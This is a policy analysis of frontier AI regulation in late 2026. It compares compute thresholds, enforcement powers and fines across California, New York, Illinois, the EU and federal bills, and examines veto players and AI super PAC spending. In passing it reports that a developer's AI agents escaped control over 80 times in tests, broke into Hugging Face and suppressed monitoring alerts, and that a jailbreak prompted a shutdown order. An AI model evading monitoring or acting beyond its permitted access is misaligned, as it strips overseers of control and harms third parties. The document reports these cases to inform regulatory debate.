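The EU's lower threshold helps less with purely internal models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25, which can be well before release. But most duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. California's law may therefore apply more easily than the EU's to an internal model above 10^26, although the EU's law is otherwise broader.

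The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November would go further. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so a company could not avoid the checks by not releasing a model.

### An open-weight model from abroad

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. It also does not limit its definitions to American companies or its revenue test to sales in California. On paper, a Chinese company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and posts its weights online is therefore a large frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI.

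New York's RAISE Act is narrower in reach. It covers models developed or operated in the state and exempts academic research, according to MultiState. A New York business that runs the Chinese model on its own servers is operating it in the state, but it isn't obvious that this should create duties for a developer in Beijing. The act also defines a "person" as nongovernmental, so it would not cover a model that a foreign government trained directly.

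The EU's rules cover foreign developers that make models available there, even for free, and require them to appoint a representative in the EU. The rules relax some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

At 6 × 10^25 operations, the Chinese model would fall outside all three state laws, as would an American one. Foreign developers with fewer chips have a particular reason to work on efficiency, so a high compute threshold may miss strong foreign models more often than domestic ones.

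### Other ways to draw the line

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be the simplest change. The White House adviser David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft, which uses that threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Forecasts give some support to his concern about numbers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators using compute thresholds would have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

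Cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above the compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers train dangerous models with less compute. A revenue test answers part of Sacks's objection, since a start-up can train a model with more than 10^25 operations and still have far less than $500 million in sales. The test does not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that further legislation may be needed for such companies.

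Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to include only about 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer's duties would depend on training runs that its rivals keep secret. And if the largest run reached 10^27, the 6 × 10^25 model would again be exempt, however capable it was.

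Legislators could test capability directly. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into one scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. A law could cover every model above a certain score. However, a developer would not know a model's score until after training it, and would have a reason to make it score badly. A general score might also miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at designing pathogens.

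Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it in November as one basis for limits that laboratories would agree not to cross until they could better monitor their models. Pretraining loss is hard to use as a legal threshold because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

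The AI Act combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities and number of users. The Act can therefore cover an efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which a fixed threshold of 10^25 would miss. But the Commission needs enough staff to find such models, and its evaluation unit is small.

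Rules could instead apply to the company as a whole. Once a developer had trained one frontier model, it would have to manage the risks of all its general-purpose models, including distilled and internal ones. It could then no longer report on one model and ignore a more dangerous one. A rule based on company size alone would be too crude, since it would cover a supermarket chain that runs a chatbot and miss a small laboratory with a highly capable model. Legislators could avoid most of these errors by keeping a compute test to decide which companies are covered, and applying the duties to every model a covered company trains above a much lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations.

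An agency could also adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by rule, and the Commission can already amend the EU's threshold to reflect better algorithms, unless Parliament or the Council objects. California would need a bill to change its threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure.

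Agencies can respond faster than legislatures, but they can also weaken a law faster. An under secretary who opposed regulation could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 and exempt nearly every developer without Congress repealing anything. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency lower the threshold by rule but requiring a new statute to raise it. As chips improved, however, such a law would cover a growing number of harmless models, and exempting them would require a new bill, which could be blocked at any of the usual stages.

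## Enforceability: what the rules can make a developer do

A frontier AI law can cover the right developers and still change very little of what they do. Its force depends on four things:

- Duty: whether the obligation is clear enough for a company to breach it.
- Verification: whether anyone outside the company can find out about a breach.
- Enforcer: who can act on a breach, and whether they are likely to.
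- Sanction: whether the consequences matter to a company of that size.

A rule that fails badly on one of these criteria is weak even if it does well on the others. For example, a huge fine won't deter a company from breaking a rule if nobody outside the company will find out.

### Promises to the White House

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released on 29 September 2026, does poorly on all four. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies undertook to:

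- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls function;
- set up a committee of the company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

Anyone can check whether a company has an auditor and a committee, but it is much harder to say when its controls stop being robust. The reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn about a failure.

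Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball pointed out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be the natural agency to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

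In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open. The accord also took effect without having to pass any committee. But the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, so it is hard to know how much it changed.

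The review of frontier models before release that Executive Order 14409 set up is also voluntary, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. In a letter of 4 August, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials decided that a model was too risky, what standards they used, and how a company could contest the decision. A binding law would normally specify all three in its text.

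A promise can still have some legal force. If a company tells the public that it tests its models carefully but doesn't, a state attorney general may be able to sue it for deception. California is now trying this against OpenAI.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A failure to follow the framework is harder to prove than a failure to publish one, because the developer writes the framework and has a reason to keep its wording loose.

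In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed over what OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under that framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Clearer standards set by the state would have left the two sides less room to disagree.

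Verification is even weaker. Under SB 53, California receives reports written by the developer but has no right to examine its models. If a company leaves something out, the state mostly has to rely on whistleblowers to find out. The act protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a problem have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

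California's investigation of OpenAI suggests what voluntary disclosure can miss. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, by the state's account, the company admitted when questioned that its agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times during tests. It had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. Many of the others may have been minor, and SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report any of them, but the state learned about them only by asking.

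Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines, so one official can leave the act unenforced, much as a committee chair can leave a bill off the agenda. The fines also apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way, but its new state office could make a real difference if its staff can tell a thorough risk assessment from a thin one.

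### Outside audits

The Illinois act goes further on verification by requiring an outside auditor to check each year whether the company complies. Auditors can read internal records and interview staff, so they can find breaches that the company would not have reported.

Audits have two weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. And if the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own plan, a developer with a weak plan can pass easily.

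The FRONTIER Act addresses both. As Restrepo describes the July text, the largest developers would have to hire verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, which would also set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. An auditor that approved everything would risk losing its licence. Congress made a similar change to financial auditing in 2002, after Enron collapsed, by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

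On the day of the White House accord, Senator Thom Tillis suggested a milder certification for AI companies, possibly like the international standards for quality management, according to Roll Call. Customers might insist on a certificate, but a company could operate without one.

### Access before release

An auditor mainly examines a company's procedures. A government laboratory with access to the model can test what it is able to do.

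Senator Warner's earlier bill, S. 5061, introduced in July 2026, would give that access to the National Security Agency (NSA). PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises its terms. Developers would have to enter each frontier model in a public registry. At least 21 days before offering a model across state lines or abroad, they would have to give the NSA its weights and the software needed to run it. The US attorney general could fine a developer that broke these rules at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

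These duties are clear and easy to verify, since a model is either in the registry or not. But the summary mentions no power to stop a release. If the NSA found on day 20 that the model could help design a pathogen, the developer could apparently still release it on day 22 without penalty.

The fines also start only after seven days' notice, which gives the developer time to withdraw the model. This is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but much less so for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could download copies in a week and the developer could not get them back.

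The bill would keep incident reporting voluntary. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) compared this system to the aviation industry's, in which pilots and others report near misses confidentially. People report more freely when they do not expect punishment, so a voluntary system can collect minor incidents that a compulsory one would miss. But it is a poor way to learn about an incident that a company badly wants to hide. Warner's September bill made reporting compulsory and more than doubled the access period.

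### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of any frontier law in force. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can then:

- demand documents and information;
- examine the model itself, if necessary through its source code;
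- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules, giving false information or refusing access, so a developer that hides a problem risks a fine for the concealment as well. Developers can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU.

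The duties are the main difficulty, because reasonable experts can disagree about whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk enough. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail, such as deadlines of two days for an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for one on a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of the leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused. It must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

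Enforcement also depends on the Commission, because only it can fine a developer over a general-purpose model. If it hesitates, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with Washington, national regulators cannot act in its place.

### Orders to correct or stop

The United States has no frontier law that lets the government take a model off the market, but the government has done so anyway. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. According to the senators' August letter, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June.

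The department used its power over exports, which Congress did not design for this purpose. It cited a national security concern without disclosing it, and people later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The order achieved more within hours than SB 53 could in a year. But Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days, and nobody outside could judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

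Warner and his colleagues warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models, but they still wanted a statute with public standards. Companies have some reason to want one too, because if the law gives the government no power to stop a model, the government may improvise one.

Several proposals would supply such a power or come close to it.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938, would make developers take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in testing, unless Congress acted on the results.

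Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the government order a developer to correct a problem or stop. The outline of a SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy also goes further, though its strength will depend on how it is drafted. The most important details in any such bill are how much evidence an official needs before issuing an order, whether the order takes effect at once, and how quickly a court can review it. If an order can't take effect until after a year of appeals, it will be of little use against a dangerous model, but an immediate order based on weak evidence could do a company great harm.

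Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the default. A developer can go ahead under a stop-order system unless an official intervenes, but under a licensing system it has to wait for approval. The choice matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because delay then lets the developer proceed in a stop-order system and blocks it in a licensing system.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments with outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

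The plan covers models before release, which most of the other proposals do not. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, evaluators inside the company would be more likely to see the danger than an agency that waited for a release date. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using the law to keep out competitors. Resident evaluators could indeed take up a much larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Anthropic's. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers or paying for the evaluators, and the criticism doesn't show that the testing is unnecessary.

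### How much the fines would hurt

In January 2026 OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion. Take a developer with exactly that much:

- Under SB 53, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of yearly revenue. The company earns that much in about 26 minutes.
- Under the AI Act, the maximum of 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

The European maximum is 600 times the Californian one, but the gap is smaller for smaller companies. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's maximum is 0.2% of revenue, and the European maximum is slightly more than 3% because it cannot fall below €15 million.

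The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose the $20 billion developer could gain $100 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model a month early, and expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is $500,000 under SB 53 and $300 million under the AI Act. The Californian fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to pay, while the European one would if the company thought its chance of paying was more than one in six.

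Fines for several violations could add up, though it would take 100 maximum fines under SB 53 to reach $100 million. A year of minimum daily fines would come to $36.5 million under S. 5061, or about 0.2% of this company's revenue, and $365 million under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, or 1.8%.

This calculation leaves out some of what companies fear. A lawsuit can frighten investors, and a proven breach can drive away customers. Duball noted that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its IPO prospectus. A company preparing to sell shares may care more about a public finding that it broke a safety law than about the $1 million penalty.

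### Enforcement so far

The frontier laws already in force have a short known enforcement record. California found that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and by early December the European Commission had only requested information.

The most important case so far rests on much older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the case as being about knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

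According to Xinhua, the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Press accounts do not list SB 53 as a ground, which fits the state's earlier finding about the reporting threshold. SB 53 could still play a part in this case or a later one, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

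Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But in a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading brochures and other communications one by one, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million. The total here could likewise depend on how many misleading statements the state can prove.

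The court order probably matters more than the money. A judge could require outside monitoring or better isolation of test environments, neither of which SB 53 requires, and OpenAI would be in contempt if it disobeyed. The older laws also have no compute threshold and can apply to a model that was never released.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other careful developers had the same problem, it is harder to argue that OpenAI's precautions were unusually poor. But pointing to a shared problem is a weaker answer to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, because a company can describe a shared problem honestly. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation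 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Bonta drew part of his case from OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Using disclosures as evidence gives other developers a reason to publish less. Mandatory reports reduce that problem because a company cannot protect itself by staying quiet. This may be the best argument for SB 53's approach, even though its fines are small.

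General laws are a slow substitute for specific ones. The case could take years, and the court will have to decide after the event what safeguards OpenAI should have had. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims, including one against former makers of lead paint, but that case took well over a decade.

Private parties have also sued OpenAI over the same attack, in a class action under California's computer fraud law, Duball reported. At least eight other states had sued OpenAI by November, but those cases concern consumer protection rather than catastrophic risk, and allege that its chatbot harmed children and other users.

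### Do stronger bills stall more often?

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest. "Order" in the fifth column means the government could make a developer change, withhold or withdraw a model, or stop training it.

| Rule | Duty | Verifier | Enforcer | Maximum penalty or order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Auditor working with the company | None | None | Promise |
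| Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may submit models for review | Federal agencies | None | None | Voluntary programme |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State offices; in Illinois also outside auditors | State attorneys general | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Law in California; law from January 2027 in the others |
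| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | Register models and give access 21 days before release | NSA | US attorney general | At least $100,000 a day, with a week to withdraw the model first | Bill without cosponsors |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy Department | Federal government | At least $1 million a day; no release without taking part | Bill, no vote |
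| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | European Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; order | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Licensed outside organisations | Commerce Department | Order | Bill, no vote |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing and a wait before using much stronger models | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Federal government | Order, including a block on training | Proposal |

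At first sight, weaker rules seem to have been easier to put into effect in the United States. The promises took effect at once, disclosure laws passed in three states, and everything stronger has yet to take effect. California and New York offer the best evidence, because each considered a strong and a weak version of a similar law. The strong versions, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, would have banned the release of dangerous models, and neither took effect in that form. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act have no such ban, and all three became law.

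Five texts are weak evidence that a text's strength affects whether it fails. If two of the five had failed at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two with release bans. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests because the texts are not independent, since the amended RAISE Act grew out of both the original and SB 53.

Congress provides almost no evidence on whether a bill's strength affects its chances of passing, because it has not passed any frontier safety law, weak or strong. Senator Kennedy's mild "kill switch" bill failed at the same step as Warner's stricter one.

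The causation may also run the other way, with some bills being strong partly because nobody expected them to pass. A sponsor who expects a bill to pass has to bargain over each clause, while one who mainly wants to start a debate can ask for whatever seems right. Warner had no cosponsors to accommodate on S. 5061.

The EU is the main exception to the pattern, since its law allows heavier fines and stronger orders than any American state law. No single official could veto it, which may suggest that the procedure matters as much as the strength of the rule. But the EU also has a different political culture and no large AI industry to protect, so this one case cannot show how much the procedure mattered.

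Illinois's law is stronger than California's because it requires audits, yet the bill passed almost unanimously and the governor signed it. Resistance in the states seems to have focused on the power to stop a release, rather than growing steadily with each added duty. California could test this in 2027 if its legislators send the new governor a bill with the emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November.

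## Is the power to block a danger or a safeguard?

In 2024 majorities in both houses of California's Legislature voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous AI models, and one governor stopped them. The argument that such power is dangerous where AI is concerned has five premises:

1. A frontier model may cause a catastrophe before legislators pass a law that could prevent it.
2. A majority of legislators would pass such a law if they got to vote on it.
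3. They don't pass it because someone blocks them.
4. The blocked law would be better than no law.
5. Waiting for a better law costs more than passing a mistaken one.

The argument depends on all five premises. Political scientists have studied how the power to block changes which laws can pass, and their work is relevant to several of them.

### Which bills can pass

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. For an ordinary US law, these are the House, the Senate and the president. A single senator is a veto player when the Senate acts by unanimous consent, but not under cloture. In Tsebelis's theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart and as each becomes more united internally.

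The European Union offers some evidence. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, points out that national governments used to decide by unanimity, so any one of them could block a law. After the Single European Act of 1987 let qualified majorities decide, the governments completed the single market within five years. This isn't a clean test, since they changed the rule partly because they already wanted a single market.

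To illustrate the theory, suppose AI rules run from 0 (no rule) to 10 (strict licensing). The status quo is voluntary promises, at 1. Compulsory safety frameworks are at 3, yearly outside audits at 5 and a power to block releases at 8. Each actor has a preferred point and supports any bill that is closer to that point than the status quo is.

| Actor | Favourite point | Bills the actor prefers to the status quo |
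|---|---|---|
| House majority | 7 | Anything above 1 |
| Middle senator | 5 | Above 1 and below 9 |
| President | 4 | Above 1 and below 7 |
| 60th senator, counting from the strictest | 3 | Above 1 and below 5 |

If the Senate decided by simple majority, any bill between 1 and 7 could pass. With the filibuster, the 60th senator also has to agree, and the upper limit falls to 5, just short of yearly audits. If a committee chair whose favourite point is 2 also has a blocking vote, the limit falls to 3, and even compulsory safety frameworks cannot pass. If one more blocker is content with the status quo, no bill can pass.

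An extra veto player does not always matter. A chair whose favourite point was 6 would change nothing, because that chair would accept every bill the 60th senator accepts. Tsebelis describes such a player as "absorbed" by the others.

Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics*, arguing that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. Magazinnik describes the order of moves in an MIT lecture in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The middle legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. If there is a bill, the senator whose vote decides cloture lets it through or blocks it, the president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

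The filibuster also protects strict laws, because loosening a law takes 60 votes too. Suppose the 60th senator, counting from the most lenient, wants a strictness of 7.5. Any law between 3 and 7.5 is then stuck, even though the middle senator wants 5, because at least 41 senators would oppose moving it in either direction. This range is called the gridlock interval.

Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concluded that supermajority rules predictably produce gridlock under both unified and divided government. Democratic control of both chambers in 2027 will therefore not remove the problem.

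The model leaves out parties, interest groups and the chairs' control of the agenda, all of which mattered in the AI cases. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) acknowledges that the model's main prediction, that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider, had lacked strong support. The prediction did hold for major laws that divide members by ideology. AI safety may fit the model poorly, since the fight over preemption put Blackburn and Hawley on the same side as most Democrats.

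### Would the harm come before the law?

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, and a government that saw one coming might not need a new statute to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took only hours to force two Anthropic models offline. Congress can also legislate quickly. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

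A law passed after a catastrophe cannot prevent it. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time the company noticed anything, and the Senate can spend more than two weeks on a contested bill. This argument assumes only that harm may come before a law does, which is hard to deny. Its strength depends on how likely such harm is, and estimates vary enormously.

### Would a majority act?

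This is the weakest premise for Congress. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties.

Most members of a legislature can want a law without a majority agreeing on which one. Suppose 35 senators want a strict law that leaves state rules alone, 35 want a light one that overrides them, and 30 want neither. Seventy senators want Congress to act, but neither bill has 51 votes.

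Supporters of the premise can reply that leaders who never schedule a vote shouldn't cite the lack of a proven majority, and that a scheduled vote gives members a reason to compromise. These are good reasons to hold votes, but they don't show that a bill would pass. In the states, the premise is true. Majorities passed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but governors stopped the first and rewrote the second.

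### Is the block what stops the law?

When several veto players would reject a bill, it fails even if one of them is removed. Cruz, Paul, Johnson and Trump could each have made the excuse that Warner's bill would have failed anyway. Each may have been right, even though together they could stop the bill.

This makes it unfair to blame one senator for the missing law, but it doesn't show that the procedure is blameless. Under a rule that let 51 senators pass the bill, none of the dozens of possible objectors could have blocked it alone. The power to block also affects bills when nobody uses it, as with the RAISE Act, so counting blocked bills understates its effect.

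### Is the blocked law better than none?

Newsom worried that SB 1047 would give the public false confidence. The gridlock interval suggests that a weak law carries another danger: it can also block a stronger one. In the example, Congress could move from voluntary promises at 1 to a law just below 5. If it settles for 3.5 instead, the 60th senator, who wants 3, will oppose any later increase, so the sponsors would have done better to hold out.

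That calculation assumes nobody changes their mind. After the summer's break-ins, Newsom asked for shutdown powers he had vetoed two years earlier, and SB 53 did not stop him. A weak law can also lead to incident reports that persuade people to strengthen it.

If a federal bill overrides state rules, its supporters have to show that it is better than the laws it displaces, not just better than having no law.

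### Does waiting cost more than a mistake?

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hurried law contains a mistake costing $2 billion a year for ten years, and that one more year of work would catch it. The expected cost of passing the law now is then $10 billion. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, passing the law now is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of one during that year by more than one percentage point.

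These numbers are invented, and deaths don't convert neatly into dollars. But the calculation shows that a possible catastrophe justifies haste only if the law would noticeably reduce the risk. A light disclosure law would probably reduce it by much less than one point, though its mistakes would also cost less.

Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to improve the bill, and Cruz's committee did not. If Congress waits instead of passing an imperfect law now, it may write a more hurried one in a panic after a disaster.

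### The case for blocking power

The idea that several bodies should have to agree on a law is much older than the filibuster. Tsebelis (*Veto Players*, 2002) traces it to Montesquieu, who thought two legislative chambers protected liberty by checking each other. James Madison argued that two very different chambers would be less likely to join in a bad scheme.

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is a modern version of that worry. Strict rules might protect a leading developer from competition even if its executives sincerely want safety. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and supports a political network that wants stronger rules, which gives Sacks some grounds for suspicion. But the state laws put their main duties only on large developers, and Anthropic asked for a compute threshold that would cover more of its own models.

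Veto players limit what a captured drafter can get. In the example, someone writing a take-it-or-leave-it bill could ask for almost 7 without the filibuster but less than 3 with both the filibuster and the chair. However, an industry has to win over every veto player to pass a favourable law, but only one to block a law it opposes. Blocking power is therefore a better safeguard against laws written to suit an industry than against an industry preventing regulation.

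A mistaken law is also hard to repeal. If Congress passed a law at 8 and most members came to regret it, the 60th senator from the lenient end, who wants 7.5, would still reject any cut to 7 or below. By then, companies and agencies would have built their work around the law, and some would defend it. The case for making a law hard to pass is stronger when the law would be hard to undo.

The same hurdles have also protected state safety rules. Senate budget rules had weakened the moratorium on state AI laws before the 99 to 1 vote that removed it, and as an ordinary bill it would have needed 60 votes. If a simple majority had been enough, Republican leaders would have needed to win over only three of the party's six likely opponents, with the vice president breaking the tie. If the filibuster were abolished to pass AI safety rules, others would probably use the change to override them.

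Tsebelis doesn't take a side, noting that whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo. He also thinks quick decisions are valuable when an outside shock disrupts something that was working well. AI fits that description better than most subjects, because blocking a bill leaves the law unchanged while the models continue to improve.

His theory also predicts that judges and officials will become more active when legislators are deadlocked. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, both based on older laws, fit that prediction.

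### Money for and against AI rules

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated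 nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and $21.3 million of that concerned one candidate, according to Sledge. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry.

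The table shows that race and four others. The Colorado figures are from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the rest are from Sataua.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that favours data centres) | Graham lost |
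| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future); $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |

### What the money achieved

It is hard to tell from these results what the money did. Bores, a leading supporter of AI rules, lost although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. He might have lost even without the attacks, or done worse without the help. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

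Win rates are no better as evidence, because committees can raise them by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The losses in November don't prove that AI money repels voters, either. Graham's opponent did use it against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". But it was a bad night for Republicans, and *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) described losses for billionaires who spent on quite different causes.

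Campaign money could still stop bills if legislators drop them for fear of losing as Bores did. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from such fear, and that it has now weakened. Nobody can count the AI bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. But fear did not stop everyone in the states. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act two weeks after Bores lost, and Newsom asked for tougher rules in September.

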